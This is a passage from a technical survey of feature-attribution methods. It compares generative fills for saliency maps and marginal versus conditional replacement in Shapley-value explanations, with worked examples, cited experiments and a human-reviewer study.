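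Major and colleagues checked the fills with the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen scan with a mass above a randomly chosen healthy one. It was 0.89 for the original scans, 0.88 after they refilled random patches of healthy tissue, and 0.83 after they refilled the masses. They take this to confirm that the generator changes the score only where it should. But if the masses had been the classifier's only evidence and the fills had removed them without a trace, the AUC would have fallen to about 0.5. The classifier seems to have relied largely on something else, such as tissue outside the marked outlines or other differences between the two groups of scans. Traces of the filling could also have contributed, but refilling healthy tissue barely changed the AUC, which suggests that their effect was small.

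The regions from their search covered about 2% of the breast. The centres of these regions were on average 137 pixels from the centre of the marked mass, compared with 144 to 200 for class activation maps and 163 to 166 for gradient maps, two common alternatives. A distance of 137 pixels is still almost a quarter of the longer side of a 576 by 448 picture.

In *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021) looked for fills that are realistic but do not reproduce the original. A knockoff is an artificial copy of the data, made without using the label and designed to correlate as weakly as possible with the original. Swapping any fixed set of pixels with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of picture and knockoff unchanged, so a picture with some pixels replaced by knockoffs still follows the data distribution. This guarantee applies when the set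 is chosen without using the picture. A search uses the picture to choose its set, so it can still produce unusual mixtures.

Popescu and colleagues combined knockoffs with the dropout search on handwritten digits. With the objective for a sufficient region and a cut-off of 0.5, knockoffs had the best saliency metric, at −0.391, compared with −0.334 for VAE fills and −0.228 for the background colour. Their advantage over VAE fills came from the digits 0, 1, 3 and 8, and VAE fills did better on the other six. Knockoffs worked well when they resembled a different digit. For a 3 whose knockoff looked like an 8, the map marked the strokes that would turn one into the other, including empty areas where a stroke was missing. VAE fills usually left such areas empty and so gave them no importance. But some knockoffs were typical examples of the same digit, and their maps were hard to interpret. Popescu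 and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and did not test it on photographs.

### One plausible fill that flips the prediction

A generator can also search for a single fill that changes the prediction, instead of averaging over many. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, fix a region R and a target class y, and draw a new picture x′ from

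p(x′ | x′ agrees with x outside R, and the classifier predicts y for x′)

The two approaches can select different regions. Suppose a picture has a score of 0.90, the prediction flips when the score falls below 0.50, and two patches of equal size are candidates.

| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores after plausible fills | 0.60 every time | 0.90 in 95% of cases, 0.10 in 5% |
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.86 |
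| Lowest score | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Patch A is far more important than patch B when importance is measured by the average. But a search for a flip selects B, because one in twenty plausible fills of B flips the prediction and no plausible fill of A does. The formula of Sobieski and colleagues returns only fills that flip the prediction, so it gives the same kind of picture whether such fills make up 5% or 95% of the plausible ones. An average would preserve that percentage.

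In a model with two classes and a threshold of 0.5, if the average score over a region's possible fills is below 0.5, at least one of those fills must score below 0.5. So any region that destroys the prediction on average can also flip it, and the smallest region that can flip the prediction is never larger than the smallest region that destroys it on average.

Sobieski and colleagues introduced the fixed region because earlier methods edited the whole picture. To turn a jay into a bulbul, one method changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change had affected the classifier's output. Their method adds noise to the region and removes it step by step. At each step, the generator predicts the finished picture, and the classifier's gradient on that prediction pushes the fill towards the target class. Taking the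 gradient on the noisy picture gave unrealistic fills, since the classifier had not been trained on such noise.

Adding a tiger's colouring to only the paws or only the snout could change the label from "cat" to "tiger". This shows that tiger markings on the paws are enough to produce the "tiger" label, but not that the paws had supported the "cat" label.

Their results suggest that repainting almost any region can flip the prediction. They used three pairs of similar animals, such as cheetahs and cougars. When an importance map selected the regions, which covered 10% to 30% of the picture, 94.7% to 100% of attempts succeeded. When they assigned regions to pictures at random, the success rates were 87.6% to 96.9% for regions covering 10–20% of the picture and 92.2% to 99.6% for those covering 20–30%. With a generator this flexible, at least for classes that look alike, we learn little about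 a region from whether repainting it can flip the prediction, and more from what the generator had to paint there.

*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) describes a way to choose the region automatically. The first round edits the whole picture through an autoencoder's compressed code until the prediction flips or 25 steps have passed. The gradients from this round show where the edits were concentrated, and a second round may change only that area. On 100 pictures of zebras and sorrel horses, restricting the area lowered the FID, a measure of how far a set of pictures differs from real ones, from 70.1 to 48.6, while the flip rate fell only from 100% to 99%. The region marks where edits most easily pushed the classifier towards the other class, which need not be the region its original prediction relied on.

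The replacement can also come from a real photograph. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) replaces parts of one picture with the corresponding parts of a picture from another class, such as one bird's head with another's. The resulting image is made of real parts but may combine them in a way not found in real photographs.

### Whose idea of plausible

A map made with generative fills depends on what the generator has learned as well as on the classifier, so different generators can produce different maps for the same classifier. The normal distribution used by Zintgraf and colleagues can continue a texture but could hardly generate an eye, and Agarwal and Nguyen's GAN pastes feathers into a background. Repeating the analysis with another generator is a practical way to check how much the choice matters. Agarwal and Nguyen tried a later version of their GAN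 and found no significant change in the overall results, which is somewhat reassuring, though the two versions are closely related.

The generator may also have been trained on different pictures than the classifier. Sobieski and colleagues warn against using Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 5 billion pictures, to explain a classifier trained on about 1 million, because it can paint things that look realistic to people but were not in the classifier's training data. They therefore used a generator trained on the classifier's own data. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) instead uses large pretrained generators without retraining, because training one for each dataset takes a lot of computation at high resolution. Fills from such generators can be useful for testing how a classifier will perform on unfamiliar pictures after release. But when they are used to explain an ordinary prediction,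 they bring back the off-distribution problem, which is harder to notice than with a grey square because the fills look realistic.

The choice of replacement can also raise or lower the importance of context. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, Chang and colleagues' map marks part of the net around the fish, while Dabkowski and Gal's map does not. Chang and colleagues suggest that the net was relevant to the classifier, but it may instead have been relevant to the generator.

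Suppose a classifier returns 1 if it sees a fish and 0 otherwise, and ignores nets. Suppose also that 10% of all pictures contain a net, and that a fish appears in 80% of the pictures with a net and 10% of those without. For a picture with both, a perfect generator gives these average scores:

| What stays visible | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fish and net | 1.00 |
| Fish only | 1.00 |
| Net only | 0.80 |
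| Neither | 0.17 |

Removing only the fish lowers the score to just 0.80, because the generator usually puts another fish in the net. The removed region has to include the net to bring the score below 0.5, although the classifier doesn't use the net. If a score of 0.75 counts as preserving the prediction, keeping only the net is enough to preserve it.

The opposite error occurs when the classifier does use the context. If it relies on the water and the generator always paints water around a visible fish, replacing the water does not change the score, so the water appears unimportant. A grey fill can help distinguish the two cases. Greying out the net would leave the first classifier's score at 1, while greying out the water could lower the second classifier's score, though part of that drop might come from the grey itself.

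## Correlated features: when another feature carries the same information

A fishing net in a photograph suggests a fish, and a child's age suggests the child's height. When features are correlated like this, removing one leaves part of its information in the others, and the replacement rule can either use that information or ignore it. The effect of this choice is clearest in tables, because replacement values can come from other rows and no image generator is needed.

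As before, K is the set of features that stay and R is the region that goes. Write v(K) for the model's average output after the replacement. The two rules are:

- Marginal replacement: v(K) = average of f(x_K, X_R), with X_R drawn from p(x_R)
- Conditional replacement: v(K) = average of f(x_K, X_R), with X_R drawn from p(x_R | x_K)

Marginal replacement takes the removed values from a random row, regardless of the kept features' values. Conditional replacement takes them from rows that match the input on the kept features, and the generative fills for photographs approximate this rule. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call the first rule "interventional" and the second "observational". The two rules give the same answer for every model only if the features are independent.

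### One model, two answers

Suppose a model takes two input features, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. Each feature follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.9. The input is (1, 1), so the output is 1.

If we now remove x₁ and keep x₂ = 1, marginal replacement draws x₁ from the whole population, where its average is 0, so the expected output falls from 1 to 0. Conditional replacement draws x₁ only from cases with x₂ = 1. Among these, x₁ averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, so the expected output falls only to 0.9.

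| Features kept | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a region counts as destroying when removing it brings the expected output below 0.5. The smallest destroying region is then {1} under marginal replacement and {1, 2} under conditional replacement. The smallest sufficient region is {1} under marginal replacement, but under conditional replacement it can be either {1} or {2}, even though the model never reads x₂. The perfect copy discussed earlier gave the same pattern, but here every combination of values is possible, though some are rare.

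If the correlation is ρ instead of 0.9, removing x₁ leaves an expected output of ρ under conditional replacement. The smallest destroying region is therefore {1} when ρ is below 0.5 and {1, 2} otherwise. If the model is used at another hospital where the two measurements are less correlated, its conditional explanations can change even if the model is unchanged.

### Dividing the credit with the Shapley value

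A region is either selected or not, but many users want a number for each feature. The Shapley value starts with no features, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. Since the change depends on which features came earlier, it averages over all possible orders. For d features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

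where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The example has only two orders:

| Order | Marginal: x₁ adds | Marginal: x₂ adds | Conditional: x₁ adds | Conditional: x₂ adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | **1** | **0** | **0.55** | **0.45** |

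Under conditional replacement, the feature that the model ignores gets almost half the credit. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for a linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with two standardised features:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The formula for φ₂ is the same with the subscripts swapped. In the example, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, so φ₁ = x₁ − 0.45x₂ and φ₂ = 0.45x₂. At the input (0.5, 1), the unused feature x₂ gets 0.45 and the used feature x₁ gets 0.05. The unused feature outranks the used one whenever x₁ lies between 0 and 0.9x₂, which is true of about 36% of inputs.

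x₂ gets 0.45 even though it adds nothing to the model, which seems to contradict the usual justification for Shapley values. In game theory, Shapley values divide a payoff among cooperating players, and a theorem shows that they are the only division that meets four conditions. A player who never adds anything gets nothing, players who always add the same amount get the same share, the shares add up to the whole, and when two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

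The theorem is about v, not the model f. Under conditional replacement, x₂ adds to v because knowing it raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object that people cite the theorem as proof that there is one correct explanation, although it does not specify which v to use. They compare conditional replacement, replacement with a single reference input, and replacement with reference inputs drawn at random from a distribution.

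"Drawing without regard to the kept features" is still ambiguous, because the removed features can be drawn together from one row or separately, each from its own column. In another of their examples, the model is x₁ · x₂, half the rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). If both features are removed, drawing them together gives an average output of 0.5. Drawing them separately also produces (0, 1) and (1, 0), which lowers the average to 0.25. At the input (1, 1), each feature's Shapley value is 0.25 if removed features are drawn together and 0.375 if they are drawn separately.

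### Marginal replacement as an intervention on the inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal replacement with a causal argument. They distinguish a property of the world, such as a patient's cholesterol level, from the number entered into the program. Cholesterol and blood pressure may affect each other or share a cause in the body, but the program takes them as separate inputs, and anyone can change one number without changing the other. The inputs are the only causes of the output, so an explanation of the output should measure what happens when someone sets some of them and leaves the rest alone.

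In causal notation, this operation is do(X_K = x_K), which means forcing the features in K to their values instead of selecting cases that already have them. Forcing a value gives no information about the other inputs, so they keep their usual distribution. The average output after the intervention therefore equals v(K) under marginal replacement. The removed features keep their correlations with each other and lose only their link to the kept ones, which is a reason to draw them together from one row.

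Lundberg and Lee defined the values in their SHAP software by conditional replacement, but used marginal replacement as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal replacement was the right definition all along, and that these changes made the explanations worse.

Their experiments support this less than the argument does. They used linear models and took a feature's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from its average. In one test, they repeatedly picked four random features from a dataset of smartphone movement measurements and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. Marginal Shapley values came closer to the true contributions than conditional ones did. But for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is by definition the weight times the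 distance from the average, apart from sampling error. The experiment shows how far conditional values depart from this standard, but it gives someone who rejects the standard no reason to think marginal values are more accurate.

To demonstrate a problem with conditional replacement, Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements in 442 patients. The fitted model used only three of them (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but the conditional Shapley values assigned credit to the other seven as well. A reviewer checking that a model ignores a protected characteristic could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

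The sign of the credit can also be misleading. In another of their examples, the model is 100x + y, and the data contain the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. Raising y always raises the output by 1. Yet the conditional Shapley value of y is about −7.9 at (1, 1) and about 16.1 at (1, 0), so y seems to lower the output when it is 1 and raise it when it is 0. This is because y = 0 guarantees x = 1 in these data, while y = 1 leaves a 50% chance that x is 0. The values correctly reflect what can be inferred about the output from y, but they would mislead anyone who wanted to know how changing y would affect it.

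### Conditional replacement and impossible inputs

The main objection to marginal replacement is that it creates off-distribution inputs, like the 180-centimetre four-year-old mentioned earlier. In the two-feature example, about one marginal draw in six puts x₁ below −1 while x₂ stays at 1. Among real cases with x₂ = 1, fewer than one in 100,000 has an x₁ that low.

These draws don't affect the result in the example because the formula x₁ holds everywhere. But a trained model can behave differently on off-distribution inputs than on real data, so a marginal explanation can misrepresent how the model treats real cases. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional replacement on these grounds in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The "data manifold" is the set of inputs that can realistically occur.

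Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that treating correlated features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. They extended KernelSHAP to draw values for the removed features from an estimate of their conditional distribution, and found that this came closer to the true Shapley values in several simulated examples. By "true" they mean the conditional values, so their tests, like those of Janzing and colleagues, start from one of the disputed definitions. Both sets of experiments measure how well a method computes a chosen quantity, so they can't settle which quantity to choose.

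Covert and colleagues give a different argument, based on the rules of probability. If a model outputs the probability of a disease given all the features, then its output for a partial input should be the probability given the visible features. They show that only conditional replacement achieves this.

Suppose a table has 100 patients and two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂. Both are 1 for 45 patients, both are 0 for 45, only x₁ is 1 for five, and only x₂ is 1 for five. The model correctly gives a disease probability of 0.9 when x₁ = 1 and 0.1 otherwise. Of the 50 patients with x₂ = 1, 45 have a risk of 0.9 and five have a risk of 0.1, so a doctor who knows only that x₂ = 1 should estimate a risk of 0.82. Conditional replacement also gives 0.82, whereas marginal replacement gives 0.5 because half of all patients have x₁ = 1. This match with the doctor's estimate is a good reason to use conditional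 replacement if v(K) is meant to be a prediction from partial information, but a weaker one if v(K) is meant to describe what the software does when someone changes its inputs.

Conditional replacement is also much harder to compute. Marginal replacement only needs rows from the table, while conditional replacement needs a separate distribution for every set of kept features. With continuous measurements, these distributions can't be estimated from just the rows that match the input exactly, because usually the only match is the input itself.

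Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value of the input is unique in the table, all features get the same credit, whatever the model does. Keeping any one feature then identifies the row, so v equals the model's output for that input. The first feature in the order therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data is enough to cause this. In the two-feature example, each feature would get a credit of 0.5.

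The remedy is to count rows as matching if they are close enough, but this requires choosing how close. When Sundararajan and Najmi accepted differences of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, features received different credit under the two settings. Aas and colleagues offer several estimates, including one that assumes the features follow a multivariate normal distribution and another that gives nearby rows more weight. The explanation then also depends on a second model, as it does with generative fills.

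Aas and colleagues also propose adding up the credit within a group of correlated features and reporting the total. In the example, x₁ and x₂ together get 1 under both rules, since 0.55 + 0.45 = 1 + 0. The totals match because these are the only two features in the model. If the group were correlated with features outside it, the totals could differ.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

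Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the purpose of the explanation. They recommend marginal replacement, which is "true to the model", for finding out how a particular model works, and conditional replacement, which is "true to the data", for using the model to learn about the world.

Their first application is credit scoring. An applicant refused a loan may want to know what to change, and changing a feature that the bank's model does not use would not help. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to the average in that order, and tracked the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much more with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

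This result follows almost directly from the formula. In a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly its marginal Shapley value on that scale, so a marginal ranking should do best. The result confirms that marginal values identify the inputs that move this model's output. The advice may not help a real applicant, since nobody can change their age, and a person who changes jobs to earn more will probably change other features too.

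A replacement rule can also specify which features to change. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a refused applicant with a reference input that has the same values for every feature the applicant cannot change. Those features then get no credit, and the explanation divides the difference in the model's output among the rest.

In a second application, from biology, Chen and colleagues took measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a response to a drug. The response was the summed activity of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group. It may drop a gene that affects the response and keep a correlated one that doesn't. Conditional Shapley values share the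 kept gene's credit with the genes it correlates with, and ranking genes by these values found more of the 40 at every position in the list.

A biologist choosing genes for laboratory tests may prefer such a list, because missing a gene could be a serious mistake. But conditional replacement gives credit to correlated genes whether or not they affect the response, so the genes on the list are only candidate causes. Another solution is to fit an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes. When Chen and colleagues did this, credit was also spread across these genes in the marginal values. If the problem is that the lasso picks genes too arbitrarily, changing the model may work as well as changing the replacement rule.

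In a third experiment, the same number can be useful to one reader and misleading to another. Chen and colleagues used a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index was left out of the model, so marginal replacement gave it no credit. Conditional replacement gave it some because it correlates with the features in the model, and listing it as a feature also reduced the credit of the others. Similarly, x₁ in the two-feature example gets all the credit if it is the only feature listed, but only 0.55 if x₂ is listed too.

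Chen and colleagues see this as a possible way to detect bias. If a lender removes a sensitive column but the model still uses other columns that reveal the same information, conditional values could expose this. They add that a simple analysis of correlations would also find such substitutes. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite mistake, in which a reviewer takes the credit as proof that the model uses the column. Both concerns are reasonable, and a reader cannot tell from the credit alone whether the model uses the column or only its correlates.

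Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) are more sceptical of the method, whatever the choice of v. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, they argue that Shapley values do not generally give people what they expect from an explanation, and advise against them except in narrow settings with a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues reply that having two versions is not a flaw, because each answers a meaningful question. Their reply works only if users know which question they are asking, and the gene experiment shows that one project may involve asking both what the fitted model uses and which genes affect the response.

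### Intervening only where the data are

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, look for a compromise. They keep the idea of an intervention but count only the altered inputs that fall within a set Z of realistic ones:

v(K) = average of f(X), given do(X_K = x_K) and X in Z

In the simplest case, this means drawing the removed features by marginal replacement, discarding every altered input outside Z, and averaging the output over the rest. Z is a set of permitted inputs, as in the search for the smallest region, but here it determines which inputs are averaged. Z could be the densest part of the distribution that holds 99% of the data. In practice, a second classifier has to estimate which inputs belong to Z.

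In the two-feature example, Z is an ellipse around the diagonal. The table shows the results of removing x₁ for several sizes of Z, with the two original rules for comparison.

| Rule | Expected output without x₁ | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ | Smallest destroying region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | {1} |
| Z holds 99.9% of the data | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.20 | {1} |
| Z holds 99% | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.27 | {1, 2} |
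| Z holds 95% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.33 | {1, 2} |
| Conditional | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.45 | {1, 2} |

Even when the set contains 99.9% of the data, the unused feature gets a fifth of the credit. Excluding another 0.9% of the data changes the smallest destroying region from {1} to {1, 2}. The compromise therefore removes the need to choose between the two rules, but requires choosing how rare an input must be to be excluded.

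In return, the explanation no longer depends on the model's behaviour outside Z. If two models' outputs differ by at most some amount everywhere in Z, their values of v(K) also differ by at most that amount. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that their replacement distribution is the closest to the ordinary intervention among all those with this property. A larger Z brings the result closer to the intervention but includes more inputs on which nobody has checked the model.

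They tested the method on the same model from the example, x₁, but with a correlation of 0.85 and a Z that held 99.9% of the data. Without the restriction, the interventional values ranked x₁ first for all 500 test inputs. With the restriction, they ranked x₂ first for 4% of the inputs. Conditional replacement ranked x₂ first for more than 30%, and the formula for two features predicts about 32%.

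They then changed the model's output only outside Z, so its error on the test data remained zero. The unrestricted values now ranked x₂ first for more than half of the inputs, while the restricted values did so for about 10%. The restriction clearly reduced the influence of unrealistic inputs, though 10% is up from 4% before the change. In theory, the restricted values should not change if the boundary of Z is exact, so the increase may come from having to estimate the boundary.

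### Adding what is known about causes

Janzing and colleagues' intervention changes only the numbers in the program. In 2020, Heskes and others proposed a version that intervenes on the real features, so that changing one also changes whatever it causes. Taufiq and colleagues explain that the replacement distribution then depends on how the features affect each other in the world.

Suppose x₂ measures a child's age and x₁ measures height. If someone could set the age to x₂ = 1, the average height would become 0.9. Removing x₁ then leaves an expected output of 0.9, as with conditional replacement. If x₁ measured age and x₂ height, setting the height would not change the age, so removing x₁ would lower the expected output to 0, as with marginal replacement. The expected output would also be 0 if neither feature caused the other but both had a common cause. The correlation is 0.9 in all three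 cases, so the data alone cannot determine which one applies.

Another version, by Frye and two colleagues, uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁, x₂ comes first and gets 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for x₁. If x₁ causes x₂, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. This version drops the condition that features with equal contributions get equal credit, because it is designed to favour causes.

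Rozenfeld noticed that averaging the credit from these two opposite causal directions gives 0.55 and 0.45, exactly the conditional Shapley values. He concludes that conditional replacement treats a correlation as if each feature caused the other, and is therefore fundamentally unsound. He thinks the problems of marginal replacement are practical. They come from sparse data or from models that extrapolate badly, and better data or models can at least partly solve them.

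The calculation is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the credit is supposed to measure causes. We can estimate a child's height from their age, or their age from their height, even though height doesn't cause age. Conditional values measure this kind of information, as Covert and colleagues intended. Rozenfeld's objection does apply to anyone who presents these values as advice on what to change.

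Causal versions make the assumptions explicit, but someone has to supply them. That may be possible for a table with age, height and weight, but hardly anyone could draw a complete causal diagram for 1,000 genes.

### What human reviewers made of the differences

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether these distinctions matter to people who use explanations. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, credit, home loans, income and card fraud. Participants saw a risk score from one of two kinds of model, usually with a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

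The study compared eight replacement rules. It assigned them at random and did not tell participants which one they saw. Each participant also reviewed cases with no explanation. The table gives odds ratios adjusted for case difficulty and the participant's experience. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from having no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average for all explanations.

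| How the removed features get their values | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each from its own column, separately | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| All from one random row | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| From rows similar to the input | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Uniformly from a fixed range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| From rows with a chosen range of outputs | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |
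| From a search for inputs with another outcome | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |

None of the rules reliably improved accuracy. The clearest explanations came from drawing each removed feature's value separately from its own column. This rule is the least realistic of the three that sample from the data without using the model's output, because it breaks the removed features' correlations with each other and with the kept features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that explanations that are true to the model may be easier for people to follow.

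Uniform draws, which ignore the data altogether, also create unrealistic inputs, but participants found them more confusing than average. The lead of separate draws over conditional replacement is uncertain, since the odds ratios of 1.52 and 1.23 have standard errors of 0.19 and 0.14. Conditional replacement may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers trained neural networks to imitate the slower calculation and produce explanations quickly. The network's top feature matched the calculation's in 82% of cases for separate draws but only 63% for conditional replacement, so some participants probably judged a poor imitation of the conditional explanation.

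Conditional replacement raised confidence the most (odds ratio 1.58) but did not improve accuracy (odds ratio 0.99). Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a machine's advice too readily. This result is a warning sign, but it does not show that participants followed wrong advice more often.

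## Models built or trained to accept missing parts

The replacement rules so far all give the model a complete input. Another approach is to use a model that can handle missing features, either because it was trained on incomplete inputs or because its architecture accepts inputs of any length.

### What an unfamiliar token does to an explanation

A common objection to off-distribution inputs, made by Sara Hooker and others, is that these inputs mix the effect of lost information with the effect of unfamiliarity. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument too weak. They argue that the cause is clear for a single fixed model, since someone replaced the features and the prediction changed. Asking what would have happened with a familiar replacement means asking about a different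 model, trained on different data.

Their own argument is about what people take an explanation to mean:

1. When people hear that a word was important, they expect this to reflect what the model learned from its data about that word as evidence.
2. Importance is the difference between two scores, one for the original input and one for the altered input.
3. If the altered input contains something that never appeared in training, the data did little to determine the second score. It depends largely on the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's choices.
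4. The importance therefore partly reflects these factors, which is not what people expect it to tell them.

Hase and colleagues, borrowing a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, call this social misalignment. Their example is a classifier based on the language model BERT and trained on a sentiment dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the user replaces the word with the mask token, a special symbol for a hidden word. Because each input is a single word, every altered input is just the mask token, which isn't in the dictionary.

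Suppose two models are trained identically except for the random seed. Both assign "superb" a 0.98 probability of being positive and "dreadful" a 0.98 probability of being negative. The first model assigns the mask token a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the second assigns it 0.30.

| | Importance of "superb" | Importance of "dreadful" |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08 | 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88 |
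| Second run | 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68 | 0.98 − 0.70 = 0.28 |

The two models agree on both words, but "dreadful" is the more important word in the first run and "superb" in the second.

BERT saw the mask token before its sentiment training, when it learned to guess hidden words, but never with a sentiment label. The first step of the argument is more open to dispute. Hase and colleagues make a claim about a typical person who has heard the standard description of these explanations, but they don't support it with a survey. An engineer who only wants to know how the mask token changes the score is not misled. They also leave the question of how much the seed affects explanations in practice to future work, so they don't show how large the distortion is.

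### Five ways to remove a word

BERT is a transformer, a network that splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, the network updates every token with information from the others, using attention weights that add up to 1. Setting a token's weight to zero hides it. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the user hides the first, the other two weights are rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4.

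Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing a token:

- *Attention mask* hides the token in this way and leaves the others in their positions.
- *Mask token* puts the special symbol in its place.
- *Deletion* cuts the token out, so the text becomes shorter and later words move forward.
- *Zero vector* replaces the list of numbers that represents the token with zeros.
- *Averaging* draws plausible substitutes from a language model and averages the classifier's predictions over them, which is conditional replacement for text.

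They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on two datasets. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SST-2 contains positive and negative film reviews. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Since the share of missing tokens was the same for each method, they took lower accuracy as a sign that the altered text was less familiar to the model.

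The attention mask and the mask token disturbed the models least. The largest gap between the better of the two and the third-best method ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. For BERT on SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. For RoBERTa on the same data, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask.

Averaging was often more than 10 points below the best method, which is surprising because it was the only method designed to produce realistic text. But averaging is so slow that Hase and colleagues removed only one random set of tokens from each text when testing it. For the other four methods, they removed ten sets and took the majority prediction, which can compensate for a set that happens to include the decisive word. Averaging may therefore be better than this result suggests.

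### Training on text with words removed

Hase and colleagues train the model on incomplete text so that it becomes familiar. Each text appears twice in a training batch, once complete and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Both copies have the same label, even if the second has lost the only word that made a review positive. They argue that the model can see that words are missing, so the best it can do is learn the probability of each label given the words that remain.

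Conditional replacement gives this same probability if the original model's probabilities are correct. In the earlier table of 100 patients, where the disease risk depends only on x₁, a model that often trains with x₁ hidden learns to output the doctor's estimate of 0.82 when it is given only x₂ = 1. It therefore learns to use x₂, which the original model could ignore. Training on incomplete inputs changes which inputs the model relies on as well as how it handles missing ones.

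For BERT on SNLI, this training raised accuracy on incomplete text by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the removal methods. Hase and colleagues left out averaging because it was too slow for training.

They then measured the effect on six datasets, using the attention mask, and searched for the words whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. The last two columns give the drop in percentage points, averaged over removals of about 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text.

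| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, trained with gaps | Confidence lost, standard | Confidence lost, trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.8% | 85.1% | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 74.2% | 73.8% | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| FEVER | 89.7% | 89.7% | 37.7 | 24.1 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.8% | 57.4% | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| SST-2 | 92.9% | 92.4% | 56.3 | 49.3 |
| MultiRC | 69.0% | 67.8% | 40.0 | 27.0 |

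The training reduced accuracy by 0.7 points on average. On all six datasets, removing the same share of the words also lowered confidence less than it did without the training, so a region will usually have to be larger to lower confidence by a given amount.

Hase and colleagues attribute this to the standard models' erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which makes it easy to find some set of words whose removal sharply lowers confidence in the prediction. They warn against preferring a standard model because it seems easier to explain. But a model trained with at least half of the words missing has also learned to predict from the words that remain, which would also reduce the loss of confidence, and the two effects can't be separated using the table.

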